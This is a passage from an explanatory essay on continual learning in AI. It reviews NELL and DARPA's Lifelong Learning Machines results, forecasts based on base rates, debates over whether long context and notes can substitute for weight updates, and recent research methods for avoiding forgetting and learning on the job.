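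This was a good test because it measured how useful the accumulated knowledge was, and the result suggests that NELL partly met its second aim. It cannot show that NELL improved by itself, because by then the developers had added new learning tasks by hand and the knowledge base reflected tens of thousands of human corrections. NELL also had no way to detect when it had stopped making progress. It found nearly every country within a few hundred cycles, but was still searching for more years later. Its early entries for emotions included "gladness" and "loneliness", and its later ones included "cavilingness".

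In February and March 2019, two members of the project's online forum, *NELL*, reported that its server seemed unavailable. The forum lists no later conversations. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, has a copy of the knowledge base from cycle 1,115, only about 50 cycles after the July 2017 count.

Large language models later learned much of what NELL was built to learn, such as which phrases name cities and which teams play which sports. They learned it from web text in one long training run before release, not by learning continually as NELL was meant to.

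### Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA's third attempt, a four-year program called Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), was closer to basic research. *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) announced the program. Its manager, Hava Siegelmann, said that preparing a machine-learning system for a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it, which was "just not scalable". Driverless cars, for example, might instead become safer by applying what they had learned from accidents and blind spots. The program's official page, *L2M*, adds that systems should become more expert as they work, without forgetting what they learned earlier, and should stay within built-in safety limits. Siegelmann later said the program was making "significant progress" (DARPA, 2019).

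Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, report how five groups did. Each system went through a simulated lifetime in which periods of training on one task alternated with tests on all of them. The systems could not learn during the tests. If $P_n(t)$ is a system's test score on task $t$ after its $n$th period of training, the five measures are:

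- **Performance maintenance** is the average of $P_n(t) - P_m(t)$, where $m$ is the last period in which the system trained on $t$. A negative value means that it has forgotten some of what it learned.
- **Forward transfer** is the ratio $P_n(t)/P_{n-1}(t)$ for a task the system has not yet trained on. A value of 2 means that training on something else doubled its starting score.
- **Backward transfer** is the same ratio for a task it has already trained on.
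- **Relative performance** divides the system's total score during training by that of an expert, meaning a system that trains on that one task alone for the same amount of time.
- **Sample efficiency** is $(S_L/S_E)\times(N_E/N_L)$, where $S$ is the highest score reached, $N$ is the amount of practice needed to reach it, and $L$ and $E$ stand for the lifelong learner and the expert. A learner that reaches the expert's level in half the practice scores 2.

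To count as lifelong learning, a result had to be above 0 for performance maintenance and above 1 for the other metrics. The table gives average results for the main version of each system, and for the latest version where a group tested several.

| Group and task | Simulator | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
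| Pennsylvania, recognizing household objects | AI Habitat | −0.44 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| Pennsylvania, searching for objects | AI Habitat | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne, recognizing objects from a drone | AirSim | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL, driving, one long period per task | CARLA | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| HRL, driving, tasks mixed together | CARLA | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
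| Argonne, exploring and foraging | L2Explorer | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Argonne, a simpler version | Roundworld | 15 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| SRI, one long period per task | StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| SRI, alternating tasks | StarCraft II | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

Of the 18 versions the groups tested, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer but only 3 met it for performance maintenance. Two of those three were variants of Teledyne's drone system, and the third was Argonne's system in the simpler of its two environments. Baker and colleagues report the total passes across the five measures as 52 of 90 in one place and 45 of 85 in another. By their published test statistics, 49 of 90 results were significantly above the threshold.

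Any average loss counted as a failure of retention, and Baker and colleagues accept that this threshold can penalize a system too heavily. HRL's score of −0.24, for instance, is indistinguishable from zero because results varied so much between lifetimes. The Pennsylvania group also made progress on forgetting. Its object-search system improved from −60.1 to −14.0 to 4.4 over three evaluations, although the last figure isn't significantly above zero. Between the last two evaluations, however, the system's sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83.

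The forward-transfer figures are less impressive than they look. They are ratios, so a system that starts with a score near zero can multiply it many times and still be bad at the task. In StarCraft, four of the six task variants involved combat and resembled one another, so SRI expected high forward transfer even from an ordinary learner.

One component of HRL's system protected old skills by making the relevant weights harder to change, and HRL found that this protection could be too strong. When the group cut it to a tenth of its normal strength in the mixed driving tasks, performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, but sample efficiency fell by about half, from 7.07 to 3.23. Each visit to a task was short, so the system had been preserving skills it had only partly learned.

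L2M met its aim of using experience on one task to help with another, but only within small families of tasks, typically three tasks with a few variants. It mostly missed its aim of learning without forgetting, on the measure for that aim. Some other aims were dropped from the scoring. Baker and colleagues wanted to measure whether a system recovers quickly when an old task returns, but gave up because some systems never recovered enough to measure. They included limited resources in their definition of lifelong learning but chose not to measure how much computing the systems used. None of the five measures covers safety limits.

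Siegelmann's example of the driverless car has partly come true, but through a method she thought could not scale: companies such as Waymo collect data from their fleets, retrain their models centrally, test them and send out new versions. Language models now routinely achieve forward transfer through pretraining and in-context learning. Neither advance required a way to stop models from forgetting earlier learning as they learn during use.

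### Whether these programs provide a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar attempts succeeded in the past, before looking at the details of a case. The best argument for using these programs as a base rate is that they were serious attempts at the same thing. They had good researchers and, in DARPA's case, a lot of money, and they used three different technical approaches over about two decades. Each produced something that learned, but none produced a system that kept getting better across many kinds of work. The parts that became useful mostly reached users through methods that avoided learning on the job. On this view, DARPA's reports of significant progress in 2019 are a reason to be cautious when Anthropic says the problem is easier than it seems.

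Three failures say little about the odds for a fourth attempt, however. If each program had had a 63% chance of success, all three would still have failed about one time in twenty. Years of failure provide a little more information. Suppose the yearly chance of reaching threshold C is constant but unknown, with every value equally likely at the start. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

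$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

The 23 years without success since CALO began in 2003 give a 20% chance of success by the end of 2032, compared with Patel's 50%, and an 8% chance by the end of 2028, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. These figures depend heavily on the starting year. Counting from 1989, when researchers documented catastrophic forgetting, lowers the 2032 figure to 14%. Counting from 2020, when GPT-3 showed how much a pretrained model could learn in context, raises it to 46%, close to Patel's estimate, and raises the 2028 figure to 22%.

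The strongest argument against the base rate is that it should start in 2020, because the older systems had to learn almost everything on the job. NELL had to learn what a baked good was from about a dozen examples. A pretrained model has already learned about both kinds of cookie, so it wouldn't confuse them, and it can check a doubtful claim against everything else it has learned. Catastrophic forgetting held back L2M's systems, but a language model can avoid it by storing its lessons in a file.

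The selection of cases also makes the record look worse than it was, because these programs are well known partly for promising so much. The selection leaves out spam filters and recommendation systems, which have learned from their users' behavior for years, though each does only one kind of work. L2M was a research program that used simulators, and DARPA never expected it to deliver a system ready to do a job.

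Broad knowledge doesn't remove every cause of these failures. An agent that writes down a false lesson, acts on it, and then draws further lessons from the results compounds its errors as NELL did, even if it starts with fewer. Developers who update a pretrained model's weights during deployment also face the trade-off HRL found between protecting old skills and learning new ones quickly. The older record is therefore most relevant to forecasts that depend on frequent weight updates, such as the daily ones in *AI 2027*. It is less relevant to Mowshowitz's forecast that written skills and context will be enough, although NELL's record suggests that errors could also accumulate in written notes if nobody checks them.

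## The case that longer context, notes and frequent new models will be enough

Mowshowitz is one of several people who expect AI systems to learn on the job without any new way of learning. Their case has four premises:

1. An employer can write down most of what an employee learns on the job, or show it in examples.
2. A model that has this material in its context can use it.
3. Context windows, and the software that finds the right notes, will keep improving.
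4. New models every few months will supply whatever general ability is still missing.

Amodei has argued mainly for the premises about context. He told Patel that in-context learning resembles human learning on the job but is "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens is still a lot, since he would need days or weeks to read a million words. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem, not a research problem.

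Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, became more optimistic in February 2026 after using new coding agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would search his earlier projects, find that a data-preparation step had caused trouble two months before, and plan around it. A software engineer might learn the same thing over weeks on the job. Samuel Hammond, an economist, gave a more theoretical reason. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory called the KV cache. Its output depends on this cache as well as on its weights, so changing the cache can make the model behave as if its weights had changed.

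Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, reduced the method to three steps: use a long context, put all useful feedback in the agent's notes file, and turn any section that gets long into a separate skill. Nathan Lambert's *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that the kind of learning Patel describes doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. Lambert expects more context and computing power to produce systems that look just like continual learners.

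Mowshowitz argues that a firm that trained its own lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat the training every few months, when a better model came out, or stay one model behind. Hammond agrees that frequent releases leave little to gain from updating them, and adds that keeping lessons out of the weights avoids some awkward questions about users' private data.

### How much work fits in a context window

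Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, worked out in 2025 what a longer window could hold. At 30,000 tokens a day, 15 million tokens would cover

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000} = 500 \text{ days}$$

or about two years of work. Nesov thought this was more than enough to get from the first day in a job to knowing what one is doing, provided the work was mostly text.

That condition matters a great deal. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, also assumes that a person reads about 30,000 tokens a day, but adds the person's thoughts. Six hours of thought at the speed of speech comes to another 60,000 tokens, and Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000. A recording of the person's screen is far bigger, since two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each come to 500 tokens a second. The table applies these rates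 to an eight-hour day and counts six months as 125 working days.

| What the record contains | Tokens per day | 1 million tokens cover | 15 million tokens cover | Six months take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the person reads | 30,000 | 33 days | 500 days | 3.75 million |
| The same, plus thoughts in words | 100,000 | 10 days | 150 days | 12.5 million |
| Two screenshots a second | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | about 8 hours | 1.8 billion |

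A context window of 15 million tokens could hold all of Patel's six-month trial as text, but only about a day of it if the AI had to watch the screen. Taking one screenshot every ten seconds would reduce the six months to 90 million tokens, which is still six times what the window can hold.

Released models have context windows well short of 15 million tokens. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of up to 1 million tokens for current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a window that size in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year. Patel raised this slowdown with Amodei in February 2026, saying that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since.

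### Why windows have stopped growing

Memory is one reason. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points out that the KV cache soon takes more memory than the model's weights as the context grows. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gives for Llama 3 70B, this happens after about 440,000 tokens, and a context of 15 million tokens would need 4.8 terabytes. The eight-chip servers that ran most models in early 2025 had about 1 terabyte. Nvidia's GB200 rack, which data centers began installing that year, has 14 terabytes, enough for two such contexts alongside the weights. A rack that Nvidia planned for 2027 would have 147 terabytes, enough for about thirty.

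Newer designs store less per token than Llama 3 does, so these figures are somewhat high. An employer might also pay for a large share of a rack if that saved a salary. But according to Epoch AI, Google decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens because it was too expensive to run.

Longer contexts also complicate training. Amodei said that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, so developers have to train at the longer length too. Patel asked whether that would mean fewer training examples for the same computing power, but the two moved on without settling it. Epoch AI expects long tasks to slow research, because if a task takes a model weeks, researchers have to wait that long to find out whether a new training method worked before choosing the next experiment.

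### What models do with a full window

A model can accept a million tokens and still use them badly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower when averaged over the full range than when averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, 8.5%. These figures understate how much longer inputs hurt performance, because the overall score includes some tests whose length never changes.

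The drop depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding items planted in a long text fell from 85 to 50 out of 100, but its score for in-context learning stayed at about 98. In the in-context learning test, the model reads many labeled examples and then labels a new one, which is a simple version of learning Patel's taste from clips he has accepted and rejected. Such a model might judge a new clip well but fail to find the message from March in which he explained why he dropped a certain format.

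Usable context seems to be improving. By the scores Huang and colleagues report, the drop was 21% for GPT-5.2, 14% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from larger windows, since the test cuts the middle out of any input that doesn't fit. Nesov had expected 2026 to bring the first public evidence against his argument if useful context failed to improve, but on this test it did improve.

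Qin and colleagues studied why two texts of the same length can be so different in difficulty. One of their measures is dispersion, meaning how widely the text scatters the evidence needed for an answer:

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text, $S$ is the amount of evidence in it, and $H$ is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, all in tokens. Dispersion is 0 when the evidence is in one block and 1 when it extends from the beginning of the text to the end. On 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, scores held fairly steady as texts got longer if the evidence was close together, but fell sharply if it was scattered. Scores were also lower on questions with more dependent steps of reasoning, and doubling the number of steps went with about as large a drop as doubling the text's length.

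Most lessons from a job are scattered like this. Patel's remarks about which jokes work would be spread over six months of transcripts, with a dispersion close to 1, and an editor would have to combine them to see the pattern. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with hard questions about long texts. Some leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, do well on the easier versions, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the questions get harder, mostly at only 128,000 tokens.

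An experimental design called Memory Sparse Attention handles much longer contexts. *MSA* (2026) reports that the design's score on a question-answering test fell by only 8.8% as the context grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. But a single passage usually contains the answer to such a question, so the result is better evidence that a model can look things up in a huge archive than that it can learn from one.

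A full transcript also contains the agent's clutter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes coding agents that reread files and repeated failed commands more often as their sessions grew longer. Some models also make things up more often when given more text. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the fabrication rate of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, rose from 42% with 32,000 tokens of documents to 54% with 128,000.

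Good notes could solve much of the problem of scattered evidence. If the agent spent each night gathering everything Patel had said about jokes onto one page, the evidence would be in one block the next morning. Epoch AI similarly suggests that a model could use its idle time to find connections in its recent work. Nesov also pointed out that a job doesn't require perfect recall. A person who read a useful book a year ago has forgotten the words but can still apply what it taught.

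### Jobs that keep their own records

Amodei's main example of learning in context is programming. A new engineer might take six months to learn a large codebase, while a coding agent reads it and starts work. He said that lack of familiarity with users' code is not one of their main complaints about Claude Code.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs had one. Amodei answered that this supported his view, because if reading the codebase gives a model everything a person would have to learn on the job, the model has learned it in context.

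Amodei is right that this counts as learning by results, but it only helps in other jobs if their records are as good as a codebase. A claims department with a file on every decision comes fairly close. A video editor's project files contain every cut but hardly ever the reason for it. Even code can lack the reasons, which is why Claude Code kept undoing Patel's optimization. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggested explaining the optimization in a comment next to the code, as human programmers do. Employers in other fields could likewise record more meetings and ask people to explain their decisions, so whether the first premise holds depends partly on how much of this they are willing to do.

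Programming may also be unusually well suited to long contexts. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all models' scores on code fell only slightly as the context grew, and they suggest that such tasks depend more on nearby text. Success with codebases is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn a job from two years of emails.

### The saxophone and its limits

Patel's example of saxophone students taught only by written instructions is convincing for beginners, but a language model is not a beginner at most office work. It might be more like a professional saxophonist sitting in with an unfamiliar band, who could do a lot with a page of notes about keys and tempos.

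The notes can also contain examples. Patel's co-writing model improved after he showed it his rewritten paragraphs, so Mowshowitz suggested saving a set of such examples and loading them at the start of the next session. Mowshowitz added that a user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary, and can give the student tools. He thought that with enough work he could write a program that played the saxophone essentially perfectly through a robot.

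The robot shows that a machine can do a job without learning it as a person would, but a programmer would need a long time to build it, and Patel wanted an assistant that improves from ordinary feedback. Saved examples are a stronger reply to his objection, though they work less well for video editing than for essays. The timing of a cut is hard to describe, so the examples have to include video, which fills the context. Cheaper context would therefore weaken Patel's objection, but someone would still have to choose examples from which the assistant could learn the right lesson.

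### Ideas that depend on one another

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, raises another objection, which would apply even if context were free and employers recorded everything. He imagines a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed. A user puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however many books it had.

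His reason is that the ideas build on one another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and within a pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Since the weights contain nothing about matrices, the model has to work up from the basics on every pass, and it runs out of layers before it reaches the advanced ideas. A human student studies for weeks and her brain changes as she learns, so by the end she understands the difficult sentences at once.

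A commenter named Alex replied that the model can write down what it works out in its top layers, and its bottom layers can read those words on the next pass. It could explain matrices to itself in terms it finds easy, then use that to understand multiplication. Alex said reinforcement learning could train it to write better explanations and to notice when one hasn't helped. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered a matrix. Alex agreed that current models would fail this test but thought larger ones trained in the same way might pass, though nobody had tried it.

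The dispute may not matter much for most office jobs, because a new hire mainly learns local facts and preferences that involve familiar ideas. A new video editor, for example, already knows what a joke is. Byrnes's workplace example of where models are more likely to fail is an odd, private codebase full of interlocking complications. Alex doubted that even automating AI research would require a model to learn a subject as deep as linear algebra from scratch, since the field already has well-developed concepts.

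### What new models can add

New models get around Byrnes's problem when the ideas are public. If mathematicians published a new theory this year, developers could train next year's models on it, and those models would then have it in their weights. New models may also help with tasks where something other than learning on the job holds AI back. Commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt wrote that this is the case for most useful tasks, usually because models are poor agents or get confused. He accepted that learning might well be the limit for Patel's podcast work.

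A new model still depends on its predecessor's notes for what happened inside a particular company. Suppose an agent with a context window of 1 million tokens keeps half of it free for its current task and adds 10,000 tokens of essential notes a day. The notes will fill the other half in 50 days. If a better model arrives by then, it can rewrite the notes more concisely or move some into files that it opens only when needed. The agent could continue this way for years, as long as each new model can shorten the notes without losing the reasons behind them.

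Longer context, notes and frequent new models together leave a gap where knowledge is private, new and full of ideas that depend on one another, such as a research group's unpublished theory or perhaps a bank's forty-year-old software. Developers can't train on such material without the owner's permission, and if Byrnes is right, a model can't master it from context.

### What to expect if the case is right

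If these premises hold, continual learning will arrive gradually, with no announcement that it has been solved. Each new model will make somewhat better use of the same notes, and memory features will go from irritating to useful, until people take them for granted. AI systems have already passed threshold A. Threshold B, reliable improvement with practice, would come next and could come without any change in how models are trained.

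Threshold C would come much later, because it requires success in every white-collar job. AI systems would succeed first at programming and other well-documented work. They would succeed last at jobs that depend on video, unrecorded conversations or private bodies of new ideas, some of which might require contexts of hundreds of millions of tokens.

Researchers could test this case by giving the notes from a real job to several successive models and measuring how much each gains from them. If the case is right, the gain should grow from one model to the next. If agents stopped improving after their first few weeks in a job, even as context windows grew and the models got better in other ways, something other than context would be missing.

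## The case that a new way of learning is needed first

Some researchers expect that better context and notes won't be enough to give AI systems real expertise. They argue that expertise requires lasting changes to a model's weights, and that present methods of changing the weights either damage old abilities or need a learning signal that ordinary work doesn't provide. They conclude that the date of human-level learning on the job depends on unfinished research.

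### Who makes the argument

Patel argued from his experience as a user. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he allowed that a model might start out better than the average person at many tasks, but he complained that it did not improve however much he worked with it.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people do, and that the field needed new research more than larger versions of existing methods. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

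Steven Byrnes, who gave the linear algebra example, thinks a model can't acquire the human way of learning by imitating human text. The text records what people wrote before and after they understood something, but the understanding came from changes in their brains. He concludes that a group of models with fixed weights and very long contexts, left alone for the equivalent of a hundred years, would not invent new fields of science. Updating the weights may not be enough either, because he doubts that language models could think of useful new concepts and train these into their own weights without outside help.

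Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains so many other agents. They argue that an agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, so the agent should keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. Javed doesn't think developers can avoid this by generating practice data in advance. If they wanted a drone that navigated by echolocation, for example, they would first have to hire people who understood the problem well enough to simulate it.

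Javed accepts that context can hold some of what an agent learns. But he points to people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's body is, and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A fact their brains had relied on for decades has stopped being true, and they rebuild a basic skill around the change.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, agree that current models lack something needed for continual learning, but expect it to arrive sooner. They score models on ten equally weighted human abilities and call the total an artificial general intelligence (AGI) score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, their name for continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first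 reasoning models, and paradigm shifts such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They think continual learning probably needs one standard breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering will fix nearly everything else.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Each ability is worth ten points, so a model with full marks on the other nine would need more than five points on continual learning to pass 95%. His forecast for 2028 therefore assumes substantial progress on continual learning, though not necessarily a complete solution. Its weak point is the sorting of advances by size, because researchers can say afterwards that an advance was about as large as the first reasoning models, but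 it is much harder to say beforehand how large the missing one will be.

### How new learning damages old skills

Suppose a program updates a model's weights $\theta$ to reduce its error $L_{\text{new}}$ on an example from today's work. It moves the weights a small distance $\eta$, called the step size, in the direction that reduces this error fastest. The effect on the error for an old skill is approximately

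$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Each $\nabla$ term is a gradient, a list of how sensitive an error is to each weight. If the two skills require opposite changes to the same weights, the product of the gradients is negative and the update, which does not check for this conflict, raises the old error.

The problem is milder during original training because each batch of examples covers many subjects, so the average update suits most of them. On the job, examples arrive one at a time and tend to resemble one another. Javed says that a developer with many users can pool their data into large batches, as Cursor does, but most jobs produce a single stream of experience.

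Sutton's cure for forgetting starts by giving every weight its own step size, so that the update for weight $i$ becomes

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \eta_i \frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Most of the learning rates $\eta_i$ would be tiny, which protects the weights that hold old knowledge, and a few would be large. The system has to learn from experience which ones should be large. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes Sutton's overall design, in which every part of the agent learns continually in this way.

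### How networks stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also get worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, since a network that forgets old tasks may still learn new ones well. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues documented the problem in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. In one set of tests, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network.

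A new network has random weights, so its units start out different and training can develop whichever prove useful. The network loses this variety over long training. Some units stop responding to anything, and the rest become harder to adapt to new purposes. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few little-used units with new random ones. Ordinary training then strengthens the new units that help.

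The networks in these experiments were small. A language model that stops training at release may never reach this point, but an AI employee that updated its weights every night for years might. Sutton hopes to combine fresh units with individual step sizes in "the next couple years", which would complete an early part of Oak Lab's plan but not the whole agent. Javed adds that developers couldn't simply apply these algorithms to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge.

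### How to tell which action mattered

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions deserve credit for a result, is hardest when results are rare. Suppose a video contains 300 independent editing choices, each of which raises or lowers its audience by the same small amount, and the editor learns only the total audience. To judge one choice, the editor has to compare videos with and without it while the other 299 choices vary at random. The effect of that choice would be as large as the noise after about 300 videos, and the editor could be fairly sure of it after about 1,200. At two videos a week, 300 videos would take nearly three years and 1,200 would take more than eleven.

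A human editor learns faster because she can narrow down which of the 300 choices caused the result. She sees that viewers left during a long joke in the fourth minute, and she knows enough about people to guess why. Common forms of reinforcement learning instead score a whole attempt, compare it with other attempts at the same task, and give every step equal credit or blame. Developers can make up for this only on tasks that a model can repeat thousands of times.

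### Changing a few hundred memory slots

Between October 2025 and January 2026, four research groups published methods that deal with parts of these problems. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced forgetting by changing very few weights. They replaced part of one layer in a language model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots, of which the model looks up only a small number for each token. When a new fact arrives, their program gives each slot $i$ the score

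$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model looked up the slot while processing the new fact, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary training text (1,000 in the main experiments), and $n_i$ is how many of those batches used the slot. A slot used in every batch scores zero, because $\log 1 = 0$, so the program doesn't train it. Slots score highest when the model uses them heavily for this fact and seldom for anything else. The program then trains only the top 500 slots, by having the model predict the words of several paraphrases of the fact.

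Lin and colleagues used their new method to teach a model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. The model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights on the same facts and 71% when they trained a small set of added weights instead. The model learned at least as many of the facts with the new method as with the other two. This is a large reduction in forgetting, but an agent could have looked up all 1,000 facts in a file. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are aiming at skills such as coding, where looking things up helps less, but they haven't yet tested those skills.

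Their model also had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to already-trained models, again with little forgetting. It also tries a second way of choosing slots, which preserves more of the model's old abilities when the learning signal is weak, but the balance between learning and retention still depends on the task. HRL's driving system had the same trade-off.

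### A model that teaches itself

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, convert what a model learns in context into lasting changes to all its weights. The model first answers a question $x$ by itself. A second copy sees the same question along with an expert's answer $c$, and the program records how likely this copy would have been to write each token of the first copy's answer. Training then reduces the distance between the two:

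$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,c)\big)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)$ stands for the model's answers without help, $\pi(\cdot|x,c)$ stands for its answers with help, and $D_{KL}$ measures how different they are. In practice, swapping the two terms worked better. Because the model practices on its own answers rather than the expert's, the updates keep it closer to where it started.

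Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills to the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model. The table compares self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the expert. The old-skills score is the average of six general tests and was 65.5 before training.

| New skill | Score before | After copying | After self-distillation | Old skills after copying | Old skills after self-distillation |
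|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical reasoning | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught the model more and did less damage in every case, and one model could learn all three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. But some damage doesn't show in the averages. After the chemistry training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, which an employer would probably notice.

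The method also makes credit assignment easier, because the comparison scores each token separately. However, it needs an expert's answer to each question. Patel's rewritten paragraphs might work as such answers, but a report that last week's video did badly would not. Worked answers helped even with plain facts. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, it got 89% of answers fully right if the helping copy was given both the article and a worked answer, and 75% if it was given only the article.

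Two more results are relevant to Byrnes's doubts about models that train themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training became unstable when the latest version of the model served as its own teacher, so they used a slowly changing average of recent versions instead. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes failures in models that reason at length before answering, and links them to "forking suppression", in which training discourages the points where reasoning could branch. Both results suggest that self-training can narrow or destabilize a model if nobody supervises it, though neither shows that it has to fail.

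### Learning while reading

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps training on the text it reads. Its attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text, covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model also updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. It learns from its errors in predicting that text, so nobody has to grade anything.

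Earlier attempts at this worked poorly because developers had trained the model only to predict text, not to learn from it. Tandon and colleagues train it to do both. During training, the model reads each text and updates itself as it would in use. The training program then adjusts the starting weights so that these updates will help more next time. Sutton's learned step sizes rely on a similar idea, that a system should learn how to learn.

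The experiments used models of 125 million to 3 billion weights. At 128,000 tokens, the largest model predicted text slightly better than a comparable model with full attention, meaning attention over the whole context, and processed its input 2.7 times as fast. But it was bad at recalling details, and retrieved a number hidden in a text of that length 5% of the time, compared with 86% for full attention. This would be like an editor learning the general style of a channel but forgetting which guest had asked for a cut.

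Tandon and colleagues reserve a fixed set of weights in each updated layer for earlier knowledge, but they don't report scores on old skills before and after the updates. The model also starts each new text from the same weights. For this to become continual learning, an operator would have to save the updated weights from one session to the next, and forgetting could then build up over months in ways that don't show up within a single document. AI companies have considered similar methods. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, Amodei suggested that a model might update its weights even while working through a context.

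### Fast and slow weights

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating some groups of weights more often than others. The fast groups adapt to the text immediately but soon overwrite what they hold, while the slow groups retain more. If a fast group loses something useful, it may recover part of it from a slower one. As with Tandon and colleagues' method, the learning signal comes from the text itself.

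Behrouz and colleagues adapted Llama 3 models of 3 billion and 8 billion weights to work this way. One test was to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers. An ordinary model could learn either language from its context, but its scores collapsed when it studied both in sequence. With three extra levels of memory, the new design nearly matched the ordinary model's scores on each language alone. The group also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights from scratch. These did better than a standard Transformer on general language tests but worse at finding a long code hidden in 16,000 tokens, succeeding 25% of the time compared with 41% for the Transformer.

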